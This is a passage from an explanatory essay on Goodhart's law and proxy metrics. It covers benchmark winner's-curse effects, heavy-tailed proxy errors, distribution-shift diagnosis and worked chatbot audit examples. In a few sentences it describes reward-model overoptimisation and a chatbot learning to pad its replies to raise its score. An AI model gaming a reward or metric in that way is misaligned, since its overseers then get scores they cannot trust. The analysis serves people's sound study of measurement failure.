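Causal failures are mostly wrong-outcome problems. Heels, like clickbait, raise the proxy without improving the outcome, so surrogacy fails. But Manheim and Garrabrant also include a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The model was accurate until the planner acted on it, so this case is closer to the navigation app whose predictions change the traffic.

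Extremal failure is a population mismatch that the optimisation itself creates. The coach's experience comes from players of ordinary basketball height, so choosing the very tallest applicants takes the coach outside that population. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can go wrong. A simple formula may fit the usual range well but miss a curve that matters outside it. Or the relationship itself may be different there, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

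Extremal failure can occur without random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs such a case, in which a model that is accurate on the available data recommends the most extreme treatment. The model predicts a result comparable to the best achievable one, but the actual benefit is zero. Splitting the data in half doesn't prevent this, because there is no random error to remove.

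In adversarial failure, the relationship between the metric and the outcome changes because people respond to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit the metric for goals they already had from people who try to raise it only because they are paid to. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

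The regressional type combines two problems. The first cause covers one of them, which is that the proxy leaves something out. If the coach measures everyone's height again, the same person will be tallest, and height will still leave out skill. None of the three causes covers the other problem, which is luck. If a company tests its models again on new questions, a different model may come out on top because part of each score was luck.

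### The best of 100 equal models

Imagine 100 models that would each score exactly 70 percent on a benchmark with unlimited questions. The real benchmark has about 500 questions, so each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score depends on how many models take part:

| Models tested | Best score, on average |
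|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 71.7 |
| 10 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 75.0 |
| 1,000 | 76.5 |

Each model's score is right on average, and the 100 scores still average about 70. The error appears only when somebody picks the top score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that decision-makers should expect to be disappointed by the option they choose even when every estimate they compare is unbiased. This effect is also called the *winner's curse*.

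In this example, the benchmark measured the right outcome on the right kind of question, and nothing has changed since. The proxy–outcome relationship also still holds. Every model's true quality is 70, so E[Y | S = 75] is also 70. The mistake is to read a score of 75 as a quality of 75.

Real models differ in quality, so a high score is usually partly deserved. If true quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the error has standard deviation e, then

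E[Y | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) × σ² / (σ² + e²).

Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage* because it pulls each score towards the mean. With μ = 70 and both standard deviations equal to 2, the fraction is one half. The top score among 100 models will average about 77.1, and the true quality of the model that earned it will average about 73.5. Choosing that model is still the right decision, but half of its apparent lead over the average model is luck.

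Shrinkage can also change which model looks best. Suppose one model scores 78 on a short test with an error of 6 points, and another scores 76 on the full test. The first score shrinks to 70.8 and the second to 73. But shrinkage treats every model as a typical member of the group, so it will underrate a real breakthrough.

### How large the error is in practice

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on 14 language model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the top-ranked model's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size.

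Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 points to the top score, depending on the benchmark. The largest effects were on two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. On SWE-bench Verified, two systems shared the lead with 79.2 percent, which fell to 78.3 percent after the correction. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 systems in a leading group that the benchmark can't reliably rank.

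With 500 tasks, a score near 79 percent has an error of about 1.8 points, so based on the simple example above, the correction should be larger than 0.9. It is probably smaller for two reasons. Most of the 173 systems are clearly worse than the leaders and have little chance of winning by luck. All the systems also attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection raises all their scores and barely changes the ranking.

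Developers can increase the effect by entering many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates a company that privately tests 20 versions on Chatbot Arena, all about equally good, with true ratings around 1,200. Publishing only the best result raises the published rating by roughly 50 points.

Selecting on noise can also lead to bad choices. In Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the random error is also 5 points. The rewrite will still appear to raise accuracy about 16 percent of the time, by 2.6 points on average. A system that keeps such rewrites can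 get steadily worse even though it reports a gain at every step.

When Hu and Tang used 16 questions to choose between instructions, the models' scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on other questions by the end of the main runs. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't reliably produce better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher.

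### Retesting on fresh questions

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new questions. In the example with 100 equal models, the winner's second score will be 70 on average, because its luck doesn't carry over. This works only if the company doesn't use the second test to choose again. If it retests its top five models and reports the best new score, it should expect about 72.3.

Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winners' scores fell by 2.4 points on average. Their statistical correction, which needs no new tasks, removed about 70 percent of the error.

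Questions saved for a retest can't be used to choose between the options. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that splitting the data this way brings the bias close to zero but makes the estimate less precise. It recommends leaving the score uncorrected if one option is clearly ahead, because the bias is then small. A small retest is also noisy. In Hu and Tang's study, 64 unused questions were enough to remove the bias on average, but a typical single estimate was still about 6 points off.

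*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that makes fuller use of test questions when developers have searched through many prompts. The developer fixes a shortlist of prompts and splits a fresh set of questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. The developer then repeats this with many different splits and averages the results, so most questions can be used for both weighting and scoring, but never for both in the same split.

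A longer test also helps, but slowly, because halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks. A million more questions will almost eliminate selection on noise. The three causes differ because more data of the same kind doesn't fix them. For example, extra grades from a biased judge won't bring its average any closer to the truth.

### When harder selection stops helping

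So far, choosing the option with the highest score has been a good idea even though the score was too high. Whether this remains true as people select more strongly depends on how often very large errors occur.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy score S as the outcome Y plus an error. The error can be any gap between the two, including one that would be the same on a retest. They accept only options that score above a threshold, and study what happens as the threshold rises.

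In an invented example, half of a very large set of options are good (Y = 10) and half are bad (Y = 0). One proxy for Y has bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 5. The other proxy's errors are usually only one or two points, but the chance of an error of x or more is 1/x³ (for x of at least 1), so huge errors sometimes happen.

| Lowest score accepted | Share good, bell-curve errors | Share good, occasional huge errors |
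|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 51% |

A good option needs an error of 90 to score 100, and a bad one needs an error of 100. With the second proxy, these errors are almost equally likely, so the score is very weak evidence of quality. With bell-curve errors, an error of 100 is so much rarer than an error of 90 that nearly every option scoring 100 is good.

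Correlation doesn't reveal this difference. Over all the options, the second proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the outcome and the first only 0.71, yet the first is much safer to optimise. But the damage requires very strong selection. With the second proxy, only about one option in 1,800 scores 20 or more, and one in 840,000 scores 100. Someone choosing the best of a hundred applicants probably wouldn't notice a problem, but a program searching millions of options might.

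El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for the dangerous kind of error is that, at a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These limits mark where the proxy may stop ranking the remaining options correctly, which happens well before selection becomes useless. With bell-curve errors and the same 0.99 correlation, their approximation puts the limit at around one option in 50 billion. If the outcome has more extreme values than the error, the proxy stays excellent at any level of selection, because a very high score then most likely reflects a real success.

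Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove similar results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the outcome and extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme outcomes, very hard selection ends up no better than no selection. If extreme errors are rare enough and the outcome has no upper limit, the average outcome keeps rising as selection gets harder.

For selection to end up worse than choosing at random, the error has to depend on the outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four results of ever harder selection:

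- *No Goodhart*: the average outcome rises to its maximum, and the proxy still helps to rank the top options.
- *Benign*: the average outcome rises to its maximum, although the proxy's correlation with it among the top options fades to zero.
- *Weak*: the average outcome stays below its maximum.
- *Strong*: the average outcome falls to its minimum.

(The terms aren't settled. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called it "strong" when the proxy and the outcome became negatively correlated among the top options, even if the average outcome only fell back to where it started. That would count as weak here.)

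If the outcome and the error together follow a bell curve, the effect is benign even when they are correlated, as long as the outcome varies more than the error. For a high threshold m, the average outcome of the accepted options is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the outcome, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. The top of this fraction is also the covariance between proxy and outcome. So in this case, a proxy that is positively correlated with the outcome at the start never stops helping.

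The strong effect appears in an example that Majka and El-Mhamdi built so that large errors occur mostly where the outcome is poor. Selecting for a high proxy then selects for a poor outcome. Surprisingly, the outcome in this example falls faster when huge errors are rarer. That pattern comes from the example's construction, so it isn't a general rule, but it shows that knowing how common large errors are isn't enough to predict how selection will affect the outcome.

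El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a more realistic case, in which a platform chooses an algorithm for recommending content. Its metric underestimates how much people come to like what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The best candidate reached a satisfaction of 56,539, but the one the metric ranked first reached only 986. They point out that a toy model like this can't show that real platforms have the problem.

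Kwa and colleagues looked for huge errors in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores mostly followed something close to a bell curve, though one case was unclear. This makes it less likely that extreme errors are very common, but the test covered only the total score and two fairly small models. Gao and colleagues found that training against reward models can still lower the true reward. A plausible explanation is that the errors depend on the outcome, since a reply filled with padding has less room for facts.

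### Ng, Convergence Analysis and Manheim

Three other classifications closely resemble the division into outcome, population and change. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) lists reasons why a team's tests may favour the wrong model. Mateusz classifies mistakes about cause and effect in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) covers metrics in universities, medicine and public policy.

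| Problem | Ng | Mateusz | Manheim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | Metric measures the wrong thing | Learning failure | Unsuitable data |
| Wrong population | Test examples differ from real ones | Transfer failure | – |
| Changed relationship | – | Transfer or non-interference failure | Misused correlations and incentives |
| Selection on noise | Overfitting to the test examples | – | Imperfect correlation |
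| No agreed outcome | – | – | Unknown or conflicting goals |

*The closest matches. Several are only approximate.*

Ng's example is an app that finds pictures of cats. The team compares versions on a set of example pictures, but the version that scores higher is worse in practice. The examples may show mostly adult cats while users upload kittens, in which case the team needs new examples that match the uploads. The team may have tried so many ideas on the same pictures that the winning version is tuned to them, in which case the team needs a fresh set. Or the more accurate version may occasionally let pornographic images through, in which case the team needs a metric that penalises this heavily.

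Each of Ng's remedies would do little for the other two problems. Fresh pictures of adult cats won't help with kittens, and neither will a penalty for pornography. Ng doesn't list change over time separately, probably because the advice is for a team that can replace its test within days. The kittens could be an example of checking the wrong population, if users always uploaded them, or of change over time, if users started last month.

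Mateusz, who credits the ideas to a colleague, sorts Goodhart failures into nine combinations of what the decision-maker got wrong and why. The mistake can be about which things affect which (*structure*), how strongly and in what form (*function*), or how much chance is involved (*randomness*). In each case, the decision-maker may have learned something false (*learning failure*), learned something true that no longer held at the time of the decision (*transfer failure*), or learned something true and then acted in a way that made it false (*non-interference failure*).

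The last distinction is the useful part of this scheme, because a decision-maker who broke the relationship can avoid breaking it again. But transfer failure groups differences in place with differences in time, which need different checks. The post also concedes that non-interference failure is, strictly speaking, impossible. If an action changes the relationship between two things, a complete account of cause and effect would have included that change, so the decision-maker had learned something false.

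Mateusz presents the categories as complete. They cover so much because they treat every failure as a mistaken belief about cause and effect. But the example of 100 equal models doesn't count as a failure, because the post defines a failure as a disappointing result that, in hindsight, calls for a different action, and no other choice would have been better. Excluding it is reasonable if the company only has to choose a model. But if the company paid to replace its old model because it believed the new one was 5 points better, it still made an expensive mistake.

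Manheim's first three causes are familiar. Nutrition researchers use people's own reports of what they eat because these are easy to collect. The reports are inaccurate, and measuring nutrients in the body would be better. When a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, combining it with others can reduce the problem. Correlations can also be misused. For example, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for questions, which encourages pointless ones.

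The remaining cause, which none of the other lists includes, is that people may not know what they want or may want incompatible things. Education, for example, is supposed to prepare pupils for work, make them good citizens and encourage curiosity, but the people who set its priorities seldom discuss how these goals conflict.

More measurement, such as phoning more customers, can't settle a disagreement about what a good result is. Suppose three managers of the chatbot company disagree in this way about three versions of the chatbot. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever version a score ranked first, a majority would prefer another. Manheim recommends structured discussion and, if necessary, a compromise that everyone can accept. If that fails, using an incoherent metric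 is often worse than doing nothing.

### What counts as Goodhart's law

Writers also disagree about how much Goodhart's law should cover. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional type doesn't belong. Even among tall people, taller players are better on average, so height is still a useful measure for a coach choosing players by height, though it was never a perfect one. The paper would keep the term for failures beyond those expected from an imperfect correlation.

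The same critique calls the adversarial type too broad. It also points out that Garrabrant defines some types by statistics and another by who is acting, which makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap or that they cover everything. In a reply, Manheim agreed that the adversarial type had needed more work. Manheim later concluded that a single person could also produce every failure that involves several people, but that when several people are involved, conflicting goals or poor coordination cause it. On that view, puffed-up hair and high-heeled shoes are the same kind of failure and differ only in who causes them.

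In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies reads the law more narrowly still, as a warning against targeting something because it is easier to measure and seems related to the goal, when one could target the goal itself. Davies treats gaming as a separate and much more general problem, and thinks "teaching to the test" is a misleading name for failing to test for the outcomes one wants.

Davies is probably closest to what Goodhart meant in 1975, and the critique is right that no statistical relationship collapses when a winner is merely lucky. If all the scores are about equally reliable, a company whose only problem is selection on noise should keep choosing the highest score but expect less from it. But someone who has relied on a bad number needs to know why it was bad, whether or not the reason counts as an example of Goodhart's law.

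### Overlaps and gaps

The three causes can overlap, so it is a mistake to stop looking after finding one. When a chatbot learns to pad its replies, optimising the score changes its relationship to the outcome, but this can happen only because the score left something out to begin with. Extremal failure is a population problem produced by optimisation. The causes are still worth separating because each can occur alone. The stroke codes would have misled researchers even if nothing had changed, and Google Flu Trends went wrong even though researchers could compare it with the right outcome in the right country.

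The terms for time, population and outcome add up to the whole error in a predicted gain only if there is a definite outcome and the company knows the average relationships exactly. When goals conflict, there is no definite outcome. With limited data, the company has to estimate the relationships, which adds a fourth term, the gain it estimates minus the gain it would predict with unlimited data. This term is zero on average for a version of the chatbot that the company picked in advance, but it is usually positive for the highest-scoring of twenty versions, so the company should score the winner again on new conversations before it announces an improvement.

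## How to tell which cause is at work and choose the remedy

When a new chatbot solves fewer problems than its scores promised, the company knows that its prediction was wrong but not why. Any of the three causes could have produced the error, and so could luck. To find out, the company has to measure the outcome on several sets of cases and compare the results:

1. Take an audit sample from the target population now, with a separate sample for each system. If cases with the same proxy value turn out differently under the old system and the new one, surrogacy has failed. The proxy leaves out something that matters.
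2. Audit the source population now and compare it with the target population. If the same proxy value goes with different outcomes, the company checked its metric on the wrong population.
3. Compare the source population now with the data from the original check. A difference means that the relationship has changed over time.
4. Score the winning system again on fresh cases. If its score drops, part of its lead was luck.

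The first step is enough to choose between the two systems, because it measures what each achieves on the cases the decision will affect. The other steps explain the error, which the company needs to understand if it wants to keep using the proxy.

### An example with closed tickets

Suppose the chatbot company stops scoring transcripts and instead uses the number of tickets closed by the chatbot as its proxy. The outcome is still "problem solved". The old bot closes 60 percent of tickets and the new one closes 80 percent. Human staff take the tickets that a bot leaves open and solve some of them.

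Last year, the company phoned a sample of English-speaking customers. Among those whose tickets the bot had closed, 90 percent had a solved problem, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Closing a ticket therefore seemed to raise the chance of a solved problem by 60 percentage points. The new bot's closing rate is 20 points higher, so the share of solved problems should rise by 0.20 × 60 = 12 points. The company repeats the calculation with two newer audits:

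| Audit behind the prediction | Solved, if closed | Solved, if not closed | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking customers, last year | 90% | 30% | 12 points |
| English-speaking customers, this year | 80% | 30% | 10 points |
| All customers, this year | 70% | 35% | 7 points |

*Invented figures. The last row pools the two bots, which handled equal numbers of tickets.*

The new bot does better in all three predictions. But when the company splits its latest audit results by bot, it finds that the problem was solved in 80 percent of the tickets the old bot closed and only 62.5 percent of those the new bot closed. For tickets left open, the figure is 35 percent with either bot. The old bot's overall success rate is therefore 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 35 = 62 percent, and the new bot's is 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 35 = 57 percent, which is 5 points worse.

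Out of every 100 tickets, the new bot closes 20 more than the old one but solves only 2 more problems (50 instead of 48). Human staff receive 20 fewer tickets and solve 7 fewer problems. Perhaps the new bot closes a ticket whenever a customer stops replying.

The original prediction was too high by 12 − (−5) = 17 points. The identity that splits such an error by cause gives 12 − 10 = 2 points for time, 10 − 7 = 3 for population, and 7 − (−5) = 12 for outcome. A company that updated its audit and extended it to all customers would have removed 5 points of error but still chosen the wrong bot.

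Pooling the bots' tickets makes this split slightly less accurate, because the new bot's poor results lower the rates in the last row. With only the old bot's tickets, as the identity originally required, the last prediction would be 0.20 × (80 − 35) = 9 points. Outcome would then explain 14 points of the error, and time and population together only 3.

The company can rule out luck by trying the new bot on new tickets and checking that it still closes 80 percent of them. This is worth doing if the company picked the bot from many candidates. If twenty bots each have a true closing rate of 75 percent and the company tests each on 200 tickets, the best will appear to close about 81 percent. At last year's success rates, those extra 6 points would add more than 3 points to the predicted gain. Repeating the test takes almost no effort, since the software records every closed ticket, and 2,000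 new tickets are enough to measure the closing rate to within 2 points.

### How many cases to audit

The number of cases depends mostly on how small a difference the company wants to detect. To compare success rates in two groups, it needs about

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

cases in each group, where p is the typical success rate and d is the difference. This gives a four-in-five chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With success rates near 50 percent, it works out as follows:

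| Difference | Audited cases in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |

In the example, about 100 closed tickets from each bot would probably reveal the failure of surrogacy, because the bots' closed tickets differ by 17.5 points. Detecting the 10-point population difference among closed tickets takes about 300 from each group, and detecting the 10-point change since last year takes about 200 from each year. The company must already have last year's cases, since it can hardly ask customers now about a problem they had then.

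Showing that the new bot is worse overall takes more tickets, about 1,500 from each bot if the difference is 5 points. With 400 from each, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so a measured loss of 5 points could still be due to chance. But that result would rule out the 12-point gain the company expected, and even the 7-point gain. That may be all the company needs to know before paying for a new bot.

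These numbers hold only if the company learns the outcome for every ticket in its sample. Suppose only 80 percent of customers answer the phone, and 62 percent of those had their problem solved. The true success rate could be from 50 to 70 percent, depending on how many of the customers who didn't answer had their problem solved. Phoning 1,600 customers once each would not narrow that range much, so the company would do better to choose 400 and keep calling until nearly all of them have answered.

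### Finding out why the relationship differs

The second and third steps show that a relationship differs between places or dates, but not why. To find out, the company can start by reweighting the source cases to match the target's mix of topics, languages and other features. If the difference disappears, only the mix differs. If it remains, either the same kind of case turns out differently in the target, or the company hasn't recorded the feature that matters.

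When the relationship has changed, the company should also ask whether somebody changed it by trying to raise the metric. A group without the target can help answer this, as Scotland did for England's hospital waiting times. If closed tickets have stopped predicting the outcome only in teams whose bonuses depend on them, the bonuses are the likely reason. If this has happened in every team, something else, such as the product, has probably changed. A company with no such group can look at a measure that nobody rewards. For example, if customers with closed tickets started contacting the company again soon after the bonuses began, staff may be closing tickets too early.

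### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Statisticians have developed methods for separating a changed mix from a changed relationship when there are too many features to check by hand. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the fact that an analyst can compare relationships only for kinds of case that occur in both populations. They therefore construct a *shared population*, in which a case of kind x has a weight proportional to

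p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are its shares of the source and target populations. A kind of case that is missing from either population gets no weight.

In a simple invented case, 80 percent of source cases are easy and 20 percent are hard, while in the target it is the other way round. A model gets 90 percent of easy cases right in both populations. It gets 60 percent of hard cases right in the source but only 50 percent in the target. Its accuracy therefore falls from 84 to 58 percent. The shared population is half easy and half hard, so accuracy there is 75 percent at the source's rates and 70 percent at the target's. The drop of 26 points has three parts:

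- 84 − 75 = 9 points, because hard cases that the source also contains have become more common.
- 75 − 70 = 5 points, because the model does worse on the same kinds of case.
- 70 − 58 = 12 points, because the target has many cases of a kind that is rare in the source.

With many features, nobody can look up p and q, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which population each case came from. They give the most weight to cases whose population is hard to predict.

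They tested the method on models that predict from American census data whether someone has a job. In each test, the largest part of the drop suggested a remedy:

| Training data | Main source of the drop | Remedy | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education (target: Maryland) | Changed relationship | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to age 25 (target: all ages) | Cases rare or missing in the source | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
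| Mostly people up to age 25 (target: all ages) | More of the hard cases | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

*Results from Cai and colleagues.*

These tests were easier than a real diagnosis because the researchers had created the problems themselves. They left out education on purpose, so they knew to put it back. An analyst who didn't know that would learn from the split that the relationship differs between the two states, but would still have to guess why.

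Their study of satellite photographs shows more clearly why diagnosis should come before the choice of remedy. Developers had tried a popular training method that makes source and target images look alike to a model. It reduced the loss from unfamiliar images, but the loss from a changed relationship grew, and the model was no more accurate on the target than one with ordinary training.

Changed relationships seem to be the more common problem in data that fits in a spreadsheet. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the same split to census and traffic data, mostly comparing one American state with another. In 87 percent of the 169 pairs of places where accuracy dropped by more than 8 points, a changed relationship explained more than half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives 80 percent.) Reweighting alone would therefore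 usually have left most of the drop in place. The pattern may differ for photographs and text, which Liu and colleagues think usually contain most of what a model needs for its prediction.

In one of their cases, diagnosing the cause led to a simple remedy. A model trained in California to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year was 81.7 percent accurate there but only 71.4 percent accurate in Puerto Rico. The relationship had changed most for educated people in jobs such as management, finance and teaching. Liu and colleagues suspected language was the reason, since these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency to the data, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same addition made no significant difference in South Dakota, where accuracy had fallen by almost as much.

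They also compared two ways to spend a small budget on new data. Adding 250 people from the group where the relationship had changed most improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 people at random. They describe this as an illustration rather than a rigorous test. A company that follows the example should still keep a random audit sample to measure the overall success rate, because a sample from the worst group would make its chatbot look worse than it is.

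### Limits of these methods

Some splitting methods falsely detect a change in the relationship when only the mix has changed. One approach trains a model on each population, swaps the two models, and treats a loss of accuracy as evidence that the relationship differs. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) shows that the resulting score can rise from 0.001 to 0.346 even though the relationship is identical in both populations. The less the populations overlap, the more each model has to extrapolate to cases unlike any it trained on. The shared population of Cai and colleagues reduces this problem by giving such cases little weight.

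The size of each part can also depend on the order of the steps, as it does in the error identity. *Why Did the Model Fail?* treats several simultaneous changes as players in a cooperative game. The usual solution to such a game averages each player's contribution over every possible order. Suppose the chatbot company also had an audit of all customers from last year, which predicted a gain of 8 points. If the population is changed first and the date second, population explains 12 − 8 = 4 points and time explains 8 − 7 = 1. In the original order, population explained 3 points and time explained 2. The averages are 3.5 points for population and 1.5 for time.

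A simpler approach is to rule out one explanation at a time. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) describes how a bank could do this when its credit score gets worse at separating borrowers who repay from those who don't. The bank first resamples its data to see whether the drop could be chance. It then adjusts for changes in its mix of products, then for changes in its borrowers. It treats any remaining drop as a sign that the model itself has deteriorated.

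Checking for chance first is sensible because it takes no new data and may save the bank from rebuilding a good model. The last step is weaker because it works by elimination. If borrowers have changed in a way the bank doesn't record, following this procedure will lead the bank to blame the model, when recording one more fact about each borrower might be enough. Wang has tested the procedure only on simulated data.

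All these methods assume that the recorded outcome is the right one, so none of them can detect a wrong choice of outcome. A hospital that applied them to the software that predicted patients' costs would probably find little wrong, because the software did predict cost well. Someone has to ask whether cost is the right outcome before an analyst starts to split the error.

### Groups in which the proxy points the wrong way

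A proxy can be right on average but mislead in particular groups. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a check for companies that run many experiments and want to know whether an early measure, such as clicks, leads to the right decisions about a later one, such as purchases. It scores each proxy from zero to one. The correlation between the experiments' effects on the proxy and their effects on the long-term outcome counts for 60 percent of the score, and the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign counts for 20 percent. The last 20 percent depends on how many groups of users are *fragile*, meaning that the proxy in that group moves in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome for all users.

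Amudala tested this on 50 simulated experiments with advertising data and 30 with video-app data. For the best proxies, 13 percent of groups were fragile in the advertising data and 68 percent in the video data. Even so, decisions based on the proxy matched those based on the long-term outcome 98.4 percent of the time on average.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a company that launched everything without looking at any data would have been right exactly as often. The long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments, and following the best proxies meant launching every time. Amudala mentions a more demanding test at Netflix, with 200 real experiments, in which predictions from 14 days of data were 95 percent consistent with results after 63 days.

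PROXIMA can also call a group fragile when the proxy works there, because it compares the proxy in that group with the outcome for everyone. Suppose a new chatbot helps most customers but harms business customers, and it closes fewer of their tickets. The proxy correctly shows the harm, but PROXIMA would call this group fragile. Amudala chose this definition because a company usually makes one launch decision for all its users. To find out whether the proxy fails in a group, the company has to compare it with the outcome in the same group. It should also expect some false alarms, because PROXIMA doesn't correct for checking many groups at once.

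In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) do correct for this kind of searching. They use half of the data to find a group in which accuracy has dropped sharply and the other half to test whether the drop is real. They then look for a few features that could explain the drop.

In one test, the researchers took a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly and moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves many poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percent on average, but by 15.4 percent in a group that made up about two fifths of the new hospital's patients. The method pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the changed mix of patients no longer caused a significant drop in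 any group. Retraining the model might have hidden the error.

Finding an unknown group takes much more data than comparing two known ones. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, the method detected a changed relationship in a small group only 56 percent of the time. A company with a few hundred audited tickets should choose two or three groups in advance, such as customers who don't speak English, and check only those.

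### Knee pain and two causes at once

Sometimes researchers can measure how much each cause contributes by fixing one at a time. Doctors judge the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, using a grade that dates from the 1950s. They now use it for everyone, although *On the Hazards of Proxies II* notes that its developers worked with white British men.

In a group of American patients who had knee arthritis or were likely to develop it, Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain on a 100-point scale than the others. Among patients with the same X-ray grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. The additional pain could have come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade missed.

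To test this, researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 patients, mainly to predict how much pain each patient reported. Earlier systems were usually trained to reproduce the doctors' grades. In a test on 1,295 other patients, the gap in reported pain between Black patients and the rest was 6.1 points among those with the same predicted pain. The network accounted for 43 percent of the original gap, compared with 9 percent for the grade. Since it used only the X-rays, much of the pain that the grade didn't explain probably did come from the knee.

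The researchers also trained a version on a population that, like the grade's, included no Black patients. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Versions trained on the same number of patients, but with Black patients included, accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. So predicting a better outcome helped even with the wrong population, and correcting the population roughly doubled the benefit.

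The network is still a weak guide to any one person's pain. It explained 16 percent of the variation between patients, compared with 10 percent for the grade. The researchers estimated that using it to help select patients for knee surgery would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11 to 22 percent. It would take a trial to find out whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

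### Matching the remedy to the cause

If a proxy has several problems, the company should usually start with the outcome, because reweighting or recalibrating a proxy for the wrong outcome only makes it measure that outcome more accurately. The company can then compare how much error each remaining remedy would remove with how much it would cost. In the example with closed tickets, auditing the two bots separately would remove most of the error, and the company could do it with tickets it had already sampled.

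| Cause | Telltale sign | Remedy | Remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | Cases with the same proxy value turn out differently under the two systems, or nobody has measured the outcome | Measure the outcome for each system, or find a closer proxy | More or newer proxy data |
| Wrong population: different mix | The difference disappears after reweighting | Reweight, or sample the target | A larger sample with the old mix |
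| Wrong population: different relationship | The difference remains after reweighting | Audit the target, or record the missing feature | Reweighting by the features already recorded |
| Change over time | Recent cases differ from older ones, even where nobody gains from the metric | Repeat the audit and recalibrate | A larger sample of old cases |
| Metric used as a target | The relationship weakens mainly among people or systems that gain from a higher number | Change the rewards, and keep one measure out of them | Recalibrating while the rewards stay the same |
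| Selection on noise | The winner's score falls on fresh cases | Retest the winner, or shrink its score | Rescoring the winner on the same cases |
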